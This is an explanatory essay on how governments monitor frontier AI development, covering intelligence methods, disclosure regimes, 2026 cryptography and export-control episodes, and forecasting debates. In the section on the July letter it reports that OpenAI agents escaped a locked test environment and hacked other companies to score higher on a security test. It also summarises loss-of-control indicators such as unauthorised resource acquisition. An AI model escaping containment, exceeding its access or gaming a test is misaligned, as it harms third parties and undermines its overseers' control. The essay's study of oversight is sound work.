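# Intelligence and monitoring in the governance of frontier AI

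## What does it mean to monitor AI development, and where did the idea come from?

Monitoring AI development means regularly gathering information about the most capable AI systems and the organisations that build them, to track how they change. Governments already do this in other fields. For example, statistical offices combine thousands of prices into one inflation figure, which central banks use when setting interest rates. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments build the same kind of capacity for AI.

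Their paper covered all kinds of AI, from face recognition to video recommendations. Later proposals focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies and projects that build them.

### How a frontier model is made

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. Developers feed the model examples, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Training takes a great deal of compute, the field's word for the computing power used to train and run models. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

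Outsiders can follow some stages of AI development more easily than others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) graded 13 companies on what they disclose and found them most secretive about training data, training compute, and what happens to a model once people are using it.

| Stage | What the developer does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buys or rents tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centers | Company accounts and some announced purchases; seldom the compute behind a particular model |
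| Data | Collects, filters and cleans text, images and other material, much of it from the internet | Very little |
| Training | Runs the data through the model for weeks or months, then refines the result with human feedback and exercises that a computer can mark | Little until the developer announces the model |
| Testing | Measures what the model can do and how it tends to behave | Published results, often too thin on method for anyone to repeat the test |
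| Internal use | Puts the model to work inside the company, often before the public has it | Almost nothing unless the company volunteers it |
| Release | Offers the model through a website or a programming interface, or publishes the weights | The model itself, which anyone can try; much less about who uses it and with what effect |

In practice the stages overlap, because developers test throughout and keep updating a model after release. If they publish its weights, it becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, and which the developers cannot recall.

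Governments have the most trouble seeing what happens during internal deployment, when a company uses its AI systems in-house. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes two dangers at this stage. A company might use its best systems to improve AI, so that capabilities jump before anyone outside notices and the developer loses control of the result. Or a small group might use such systems to gather economic or political power without being noticed. An observer who waits for a model's release learns about either danger late, and the delay is as long as the developer kept the model in-house.

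### Terms from statistics and from intelligence work

Whittlestone and Clark use "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and "monitoring" to mean repeating the same measurements over time. Intelligence agencies also divide the work into collection and analysis. In the U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works*, collection is obtaining information, whether by satellite, interception, human sources or reading what is public, and analysis is examining that material, adding context and judging what it implies. For example, obtaining a copy of a data center's electricity contract is collection, and judging, with a stated degree of confidence, that the contract points to a training run of a certain size is analysis.

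American intelligence officers developed a method called indications and warning in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts list in advance the signs that would precede a dangerous event, then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted the method to the possibility that operators can no longer restrain an AI system. They distinguish an indicator, which is a sign to watch for, from an indication, which is a sign that has been observed. One of their seven indicators is that a system acquires resources, such as network permissions, without authorisation. Their warning scale runs from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where corrective measures fail and harm occurs at scale. At level 1, the signs appear only in research settings. They expect such signs to trigger prepared responses. *Artificial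 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) is more cautious about automatic "trip wires" and treats indicators as more useful for giving decision-makers a shared vocabulary.

Face recognition shows how measurement and monitoring differ from regulation. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested more than a hundred commercial systems and found that their performance differed significantly between demographic groups. This test was measurement, and repeating it every few months, as Whittlestone and Clark wanted, would have been monitoring. A law barring the police from buying any system below a set accuracy would be regulation. NIST did not prohibit anything, but legislators drafting such a law would want its results.

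The same case shows how an evaluation differs from an assessment of the field. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do, such as a test of one of those hundred products. An assessment of face recognition as a whole would use all hundred results and also cover who is buying the systems, how quickly they are improving and what will reach the market next. The difference matters a good deal for frontier AI, because performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, itself an assessment of the field, calls this the "evaluation gap".

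### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Clark at Anthropic, an AI developer. They described how companies had spread face recognition, deepfake video and biased language systems through society before governments understood them. When officials wanted information, they convened experts, which was slow and left nothing in place for the next time.

Whittlestone and Clark thought the surprise was avoidable. Researchers had been working on the technologies then causing trouble for well over a decade, and the field constantly produced data about itself, such as papers, datasets, and scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems). Researchers had also found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance, which gave a rough idea of how systems not yet built would perform.

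They proposed measuring two sets of things. The first was the behaviour and effects of systems already in use, including bias, robustness in unfamiliar conditions, and specific cases of harm. The second was the development of new capabilities, which governments could follow by counting papers to see what researchers were working on, recording benchmark scores, and tracking inputs such as compute, data, talent and money. Officials would learn more by comparing these measures than by looking at any one alone. If scores on a standard image test rose while scores on a deliberately difficult version lagged, accuracy was improving faster than reliability. If tools for attacking computer networks advanced faster than tools for defending them, a government might fund work on defence.

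The uses they had in mind went well beyond safety. A government could keep checking whether products obeyed the law as companies updated them. It could publish rankings, much like the Energy Star label for appliances, so that firms competed on fairness or energy use. It could compare its research base with other countries' and direct funding to neglected fields. It could also track who was using a lot of compute for early warning of who was likely to release something consequential, since more compute tended to produce more capable language models.

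They thought the scheme was most likely to fail if its measurement office produced figures no ministry needed, so they advised starting with small pilot projects that each answered a question some department was already asking. Possible pilots included a national record of harms from AI, a competition to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, and a tally of which organisations held the main inputs to AI progress. Government would set the aims and keep the core datasets and tools, while universities or firms could do much of the technical work under contract. Keeping these core functions in government would make officials less dependent on outsiders and train a group of civil servants who understood the technology.

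### From public data to company data

In a footnote to their 2021 paper, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments would study what was commercially available and would seek no more information than an ordinary customer could expect. The one exception was security, where agencies might use classified data and companies might share confidential information about threats.

The limit suited a period when developers published a lot. But in March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and how the dataset was built, citing competition and safety. A government that used only public sources could no longer learn basic facts about a leading model. A government with only a customer's access also had to wait until release to see a model, and developers were adding pre-release safety tests that could lengthen the wait.

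Three months later the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and, again, Whittlestone. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build products.) They asked for what the 2021 paper had ruled out. Under a voluntary pilot, developers would send a British government office a "training run report" on each of their largest or most general models, ideally a month before training began and again a month before deployment, with updates during training and after release. Each report would contain the results of the developer's own evaluations, the amount of compute, and the number, type and location of the chips. One policy manager and two technical experts could run the scheme.

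Three leading developers had promised the UK government early access to their models that same week. Mulani and Whittlestone thought access alone would not be enough, because officials lacked the skill to run some of the tests, could not learn certain facts by using a model, and needed some of the information before training had finished. They also recognized that under their own plan, secrets might leak to competitors or criminals, and a company that had to report what it found might stop looking for dangerous capabilities. To address the second risk, they suggested promises about how government would use the information, possibly including protection from liability.

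A month later, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, published *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023). The report adopted the 2021 definitions and the advice to begin with pilots, one of which would ask companies to tell the government before large training runs. The institute too preferred voluntary disclosure at first, but if companies held back, it wanted a legal duty to disclose for systems above some threshold of risk, such as a given amount of compute. Its reasoning was partly about legitimacy, since it held that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide which facts about powerful models may be too dangerous to publish.

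By 2026 the requests had become stricter. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and protection for employees who report wrongdoing, as a minimum. Some jurisdictions now require disclosure by law.

### Three predictions, five years on

Whittlestone and Clark ended with three predictions of what would happen if governments did not adopt their proposal. Britain and the United States later set up public bodies to evaluate models, so the predictions have never been cleanly tested.

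They expected, first, that companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy systems that harmed other people, and that governments would have no tools to respond. Such harms have occurred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes criminal groups and state-linked attackers using general-purpose AI in their operations, while risk management by developers remains largely voluntary. It is harder to argue that companies exploited the lack of monitoring. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, and they did so without waiting for outsiders to find a problem.

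The second prediction was that governments would know less and less compared with companies, would be taken by surprise, and would legislate in haste. The transparency index gives some support for the first part. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of that movement comes from changes to the index, since the 2024 edition let companies submit new information and the 2025 edition changed the questions and added companies. But some firms plainly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, an otherwise open developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Mulani and Whittlestone called policymaking after the launch of ChatGPT "hasty and panicked", though their examples are privacy regulators and education officials rather than legislatures, and one of the two had made the prediction. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that awareness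 of frontier AI is still uneven across European governments. Governments do seem to have been taken by surprise, but there is less evidence that they wrote bad laws in a hurry.

The third prediction, that others would fill the gap, most likely with schemes that served commercial interests, was half right. Others did fill it, and of the seven monitoring efforts that the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed in 2023, only one, the European Commission's AI Watch, belonged to a public authority. Venture capitalists ran two, and a university, two non-profits and a forecasting company ran the rest. Commercial influence is more visible in model testing, where companies do much of the work on their own products and only some admit outside testers before release. Funding remains a worry for independent monitors. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) name steady funding from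 outside the industry as the single most valuable change for monitoring AI that slips out of human control.

Four kinds of organization now monitor AI development. Government testing institutes examine individual models; the best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. Intelligence agencies watch foreign projects and warn of threats. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes how AI features throughout the American agencies' annual threat assessment, and CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* covers a joint warning by the agencies of five English-speaking countries that models with advanced hacking skills were "months away" from public availability. Regulators know their own sectors. A medicines regulator, for instance, already deals with the firms that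 make diagnostic devices and can ask them about the AI inside. Independent research groups work mostly from public material. Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models and the compute used to train them, and the Loss of Control Observatory, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, searches conversations that users have posted online for signs of deception by AI systems.

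## What can a government do with this information, and when does it act on it?

Findings about AI development are useful to a government only if they can change what it does. Officials can use them to prepare defences, decide where rules should apply, check what companies claim, judge how far ahead or behind a rival is, and support an international agreement.

### From a finding to a decision

The most familiar use is early warning. If tests show that new models are becoming much better at finding flaws in software, analysts can estimate how soon criminals will have the same ability, and the government can tell hospitals and water companies to fix their systems before then. In June 2026, intelligence agencies from five countries issued such a warning, telling company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real incident, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems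 May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Someone then has to pay for the defences and organise them. In the United States, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) can fund protection for particular organisations after finding that a serious incident is likely. But in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) doubted that CISA could manage these payments well, because budget cuts had removed about a third of its workforce.

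Legislators who want a law to cover only dangerous models have to define which models are dangerous. Repeated tests can show the level of skill or training compute at which a given danger begins, so legislators can set a threshold there and change it later. At present, companies set many of these thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking skill and that only trusted testers would get access to its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A government would need its own test results to write a similar threshold into law.

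OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had reason to impress investors with their models and to reassure governments about them. Independent measurements help officials decide how far to believe a company. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, compared Anthropic's own benchmarks with those of Epoch AI. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that capabilities had begun to rise faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up. An official who saw only Anthropic's figures would have more reason to hurry new safeguards than one who saw both.

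To judge a rival's position, a government has to know how good its own country's best models are, including unannounced ones that companies use internally. Frazier and Rozenshtein therefore proposed that the US president question the leading developers every quarter under the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to survey industry. Analysts could compare the answers with intelligence on foreign models to estimate the American lead. A long lead leaves more time to deal with risks, while a short one strengthens the case for export controls on chips and better protection against theft.

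An international agreement to limit AI development would need similar knowledge, because each country would want to be sure the others were complying. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. The Institute for Progress recommends that CAISI and industry start developing verification technology now, and that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare for it. If the tools were shown to catch cheating, negotiators could accept limits they would otherwise refuse.

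### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly with existing computers. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so governments had already begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods based on different mathematics. The move takes years because engineers must find and replace the old methods in every system that uses them.

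Warnings from AI companies then gave the US government a reason to hurry. Starting in the summer of 2026, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects classified American networks. The companies had not broken encryption but believed that they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether every company paused. AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took a later statement by the companies as a sign that they were still running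 tests.

On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office told the public that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA the same day urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that operators were to list the algorithms they used and decide what to do about equipment that can't be updated. An executive order earlier in the year had already brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030.

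Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery on December 3. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was new and valid, and that the agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems move by the end of 2030.

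In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Both companies planned to move their own systems by the middle of 2027 instead of several years later. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret, so outsiders cannot work out how long the government waited before it warned anyone.

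Unrelated research made the warning harder to understand. On November 30 Anthropic had published results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, including a theoretical attack that outside cryptographers judged to be no threat to systems in use. Two days later, Otto connected the NSA's warning with these papers. Whitehouse then told reporters that the two findings were "not in the same ballpark", and the companies also called them unrelated. The confusion mattered because a weakness in today's encryption is a reason to switch to the post-quantum standards sooner, while a weakness in those standards would be a reason to wait.

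The government got its warning before any known attack, and the operators of its most sensitive networks got instructions they could follow. Other defenders had less to go on. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, had issued one short statement naming no algorithms, and that the experts who knew more could not talk. Engineers guessed from clues, such as which algorithms the NSA singled out in its guidance. Soghoian feared a rushed upgrade that would cost more than a planned one and might take important systems offline. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and a US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026, *The world is not ending*) that people did not need to hoard food. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts urged calm but advised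 businesses to move quickly.

But naming the algorithms might have helped attackers. It is hard to know whether the months of silence protected the public or wasted time without knowing the discovery dates. The NSA also had mixed interests, since it both breaks and protects codes. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the procedure is biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the underlying mathematics.

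### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night to make sure it complied. President Trump had signed an executive order on government access to new models ten days earlier, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* lists the two orders together.

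Two weeks later the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a June 30 letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

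Very little is public about the information behind the order. The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had to rely on Anthropic's description, which mentions only "national security authorities". A press release, EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), refers to concerns about the models' security capabilities. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

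The reasons for the reversal are no clearer. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the reversal to safeguards Anthropic added, but Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The government may have found a serious danger that Anthropic then fixed, or it may have overestimated a minor one.

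The dispute was mainly about procedure. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Existing export law had the advantage of letting the department act at once, which mattered because a model that helps foreign hackers could do harm within days. But export controls depend on a user's nationality, so the order, as Anthropic described it, barred a Canadian hospital's security team but not an American criminal.

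VandeHei reports that the administration has intervened in other cases, rejecting or pulling back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. A company outside these conversations cannot learn what finding would lead the government to stop a release.

### Why warnings go unheeded

Officials acted in both of these cases, but people often do little even when a warning is sound. The move to post-quantum cryptography had already shown why. Whitehouse complained in December that some organisations treated the official deadlines as optional, on the grounds that a quantum computer able to break encryption "may never turn up". Replacing old systems is certain to take money from this year's budget, while the harm it would prevent may never happen or may fall on somebody else. Acting can still be worthwhile if the harm is likely or large enough,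 but a manager with a budget to balance has little reason to work that out.

A government can also easily put off acting on a warning when nobody has settled beforehand what would be enough to justify acting. The companies' reports over the summer were easy to put off in this way, because the companies had not broken encryption but might be able to. Such news can get slightly worse every month without waiting becoming plainly wrong on any particular day.

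Sometimes no agency is clearly responsible for the decision. In December the NSA was giving instructions for classified networks, NIST was responsible for civilian standards, CISA was helping to coordinate with industry, and CAISI, like the NSA, had heard from the companies. Soghoian found that NIST had told the public so little that the most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. In June, by contrast, one department could decide without consulting the others. The Institute for Progress wants the White House to set out which agency is responsible for what.

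### Deciding in advance

An if-then commitment is a rule, set in advance, that a stated finding will trigger a stated action. A complete one specifies what to measure, who measures it, what result triggers the action, what the action is and who must take it. The parties can agree on these terms early, before anyone knows who will bear the burden of acting.

The Institute for Progress applied the idea to automated AI research. Analysts would first identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that activity to other work, which could include making automated research safer, preparing society for new capabilities, or getting existing AI into wider use. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. The institute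 hopes that people who disagree about how much AI research will speed up can agree on a threshold. This is plausible, because someone who expects progress to stay below the threshold gives up little by accepting it.

OpenAI handled Astra in roughly this way, matching a restriction to a named level of danger and giving trusted users access first. The Commerce Department reached much the same arrangement for Mythos 5, but only after two weeks in which no customer could use it.

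Critics object that rules fixed in advance will trigger on the wrong measure, and 2026 provides good examples. A rule set to trigger when AI broke a widely used encryption method would not have triggered all summer. If the rule had covered any new attack on an encryption standard, the lattice papers would have triggered it, though they did not threaten systems in use. A rule about the pace of progress might have triggered on Anthropic's benchmarks but not on Epoch AI's. Companies may also avoid looking for results they know will cost them money, as Mulani and Whittlestone feared in 2023.

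The harm a poor measure does depends on the action it triggers. A false alarm is expensive if crossing the threshold shuts down a model, but it only takes some of the officials' time if the rule requires named officials to meet within days, examine all the evidence and record a decision. For cryptography, a rule in stages might first require companies to report any new attack on a standard, then require independent experts to assess it by a set date. It would tell operators to hurry only if methods in use were at risk. The lattice papers would have triggered only the first two stages, while the private findings would have triggered the third.

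The objection is therefore much stronger against automatic shutdowns than against low-cost steps that officials can reverse. The Institute for Progress applies a similar test to the policies it wants now, which should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely. Officials would still need to revise the measures as models change and keep the power to act on unforeseen dangers. Without rules, they would have to improvise, and the June order shows how hard improvised decisions can be for outsiders to judge.

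### Rehearsals and people to call

Agencies can test whether they are able to carry out a written rule by rehearsing an imagined crisis, which shows them who lacks a contact, a legal power or a security clearance. Britain's response in December benefited from thinking ahead. Whitehouse told reporters that the discovery, even if unexpected, was broadly within the scenarios that the NCSC had been contemplating, and that its timeline was sufficient to manage the risk, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. This is evidence for planning, but not for full exercises, which also test whether people can work together under pressure.

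A government may not have the people it needs to act on this information. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) in November 2025, reports that most of the experts the US government would need in an AI crisis work outside it. Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. Clearance for the most restricted intelligence can take more than a year, and only US citizens can get it.

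The legal routes for borrowing experts have gaps too. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency share the cost of an expert with the expert's employer, but it excludes for-profit companies, which have much of the expertise. Agencies can also appoint people from companies as consultants, but those consultants may not do work that regular employees already do. The June controls lasted 18 days, so an expert recruited from the first day would probably not have started work before the controls ended.

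LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together regularly, and call them up for short periods with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. It could also sign "zero-hour" contracts that keep outside experts on retainer. Hiring enough permanent staff would avoid the delay, but LawAI considers competitive salaries for hundreds of specialists unaffordable, and thinks the people working at the frontier usually have the most current knowledge. The NSA is better placed than most agencies. VandeHei describes it as the only one with the skills and staff to test top models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis.

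Borrowed experts bring conflicts of interest. Many hold shares or options in AI companies and would be reluctant to sell them for a few weeks of public service. Relaxing the conflict-of-interest rules would attract more people but give companies more influence over decisions about themselves. A reserve corps could address part of the problem by recording members' holdings in advance and keeping Anthropic shareholders, for example, off a case like the one in June. But the more a crisis depends on the inner workings of one company's model, the harder it will be to find experts who understand the model and have no ties to the company.

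## Is the work worth doing whether AI advances quickly or slowly?

Monitoring takes public money, skilled staff and some of the companies' time. Its benefits depend partly on how fast AI improves, which experts disagree about. Some expect AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve very quickly. Others expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Many people are unsure. All three groups want governments to know more about AI, but they ask for different information because they worry about different things.

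### Fast progress: warning while governments can still act

The best-known account of fast progress is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about a fictional company called OpenBrain. A co-author summarised the timetable in *Introducing AI 2027*. In 2027, AI agents become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. Each new system helps to build a better one, and by early 2028 this produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The US government grasps what is happening only in early 2027, which leaves it about a year to respond.

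The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), is a recommendation in which the United States and China together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes the deal. Both countries ban very rapid improvement driven by automated AI research. Frontier developers publish what their training data centers are doing, including model designs and safety methods, while data centers that serve customers stay private. Publication would help safety researchers, expose dangerous practices, and let each country check that the other was complying.

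The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is more pessimistic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote that AI development on its present course is likely to end in human extinction, and that the world should eventually halt frontier work until it can continue safely. They want governments to start by building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development if they decide to. Monitoring is an essential part of it, since a government can't stop a project it doesn't know about. Barnett and Scher think people who doubt the risk of extinction should want an Off Switch too, because the same equipment and powers would help against terrorism and international instability.

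Barnett then asked how governments might lose this ability. *The Closing Window* argues that governments could prevent a dangerous model much more easily than they could contain an existing one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which fill buildings that inspectors can find, but running the finished model takes only a few. Even if a country deleted a dangerous model, it couldn't prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy.

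Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. Those five include the release of a dangerous model and research that lets developers reach the same ability with less compute. Estimates of how much such research reduces the compute needed range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. At those rates, a training run that takes 60,000 chips today would take between 1,000 and 20,000 a year from now, and inspections designed for large data centers might miss it.

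People who hold this view therefore want to know early where the chips are and how much AI research AI systems already do. Barnett argues that a government should be ready to step in before anyone trains a system that can automate AI research, because such a system could find further savings in compute without any large training run that would reveal it.

### Gradual progress: evidence of use and harm

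Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and about as slowly. A company that buys a more capable model still has to build products around it, reorganise its staff and satisfy its regulators.

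They also think tests of a model reveal little about the harm it will do, because harm depends on how people use it. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether the request came from a marketer or a fraudster. The best defences against fraud are mostly outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training, and those against biological weapons are in the screening of orders for dangerous materials.

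On this view, governments should find out how people use AI, how it fails and whom it hurts. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth" of knowledge about how criminals and other attackers use it. The AI Incident Database collects cases from news reports, so it contains the failures that journalists hear about and find interesting. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest tracking how quickly organisations adopt AI for consequential tasks, and whether new abilities help attackers or defenders more in each field. With that information, governments can invest in resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

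Misuse can still happen fast. In a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. They put the gap between the best models and those that anyone can use at a few months at most. They therefore regard voluntary government testing before release as a fairly mild step that could give defenders time to prepare. Someone who expects AI to take decades to transform the economy can still want warnings about hacking to arrive within weeks.

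### The July letter and the five criteria

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. A week later, employees of the leading developers published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

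*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a letter from AI company employees that eventually drew more than 1,300 signatures. The employees wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said that society might need more time, but that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support work on the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff but only about 2% of Google DeepMind's.

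The narrow request let people sign without deciding whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. But Nate Soares of MIRI complained that phrases such as "may need" hid how dangerous many experts believe the technology to be. The letter also leaves out what evidence would justify using the tools, which is what its signatories are most likely to disagree about.

The Institute for Progress examined the letter's reasoning in August. It found evidence that companies were getting closer to automating AI research, though little on how much this would speed up progress. It thought the claims about serious risks, and about pacing as the right response, rested more on argument than on measurement. It nevertheless wanted the government to prepare, and proposed five criteria for choosing what to do now. A policy should:

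- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely;
- avoid putting the more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

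Some kinds of monitoring meet these criteria more easily than others. A public office that tests models for hacking skill would help hospitals and banks even if AI never automated AI research. A voluntary scheme might burden careful companies and leave careless ones alone, which would count against it under the fourth criterion. Confidential reports to a single powerful agency could fail the fifth criterion if officials used them to favour one company.

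Others who are unsure about the pace reach similar conclusions. In LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock advise governments to avoid strict rules for now while they build the ability to make good ones later. To build that ability, they recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, recommends twenty policies meant to hold up across five possible futures, from US-Chinese competition to international cooperation.

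### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. Both sides agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models during training as well as at the end, and that governments need their own experts to follow the industry. They also agreed that very rapid improvement inside a company would be dangerous if it happened in secret, and that governments should watch for it.

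The authors' forecasts had moved a little closer together. The three from *AI 2027* now gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can, two to four years later than they had forecast in April. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Like *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to reach expert scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but they disagree about what such scores show. Narayanan and Kapoor think a high score on a programming benchmark is weak evidence that AI can replace a programmer. *AI 2027* treats benchmarks of research engineering as important evidence of how close automated AI research is. Collecting only benchmark scores would therefore do little to resolve this disagreement. A government would learn more by also measuring how much of a company's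 actual research AI does and how much faster the company progresses as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves, so these measurements could change minds on both sides.

The authors disagree much more about how a government should respond to alarming results. The AI Futures Project wants a ban on the fastest kind of automated AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

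### What is a test worth?

The value of information is the amount by which it improves the expected result of a decision. The following figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

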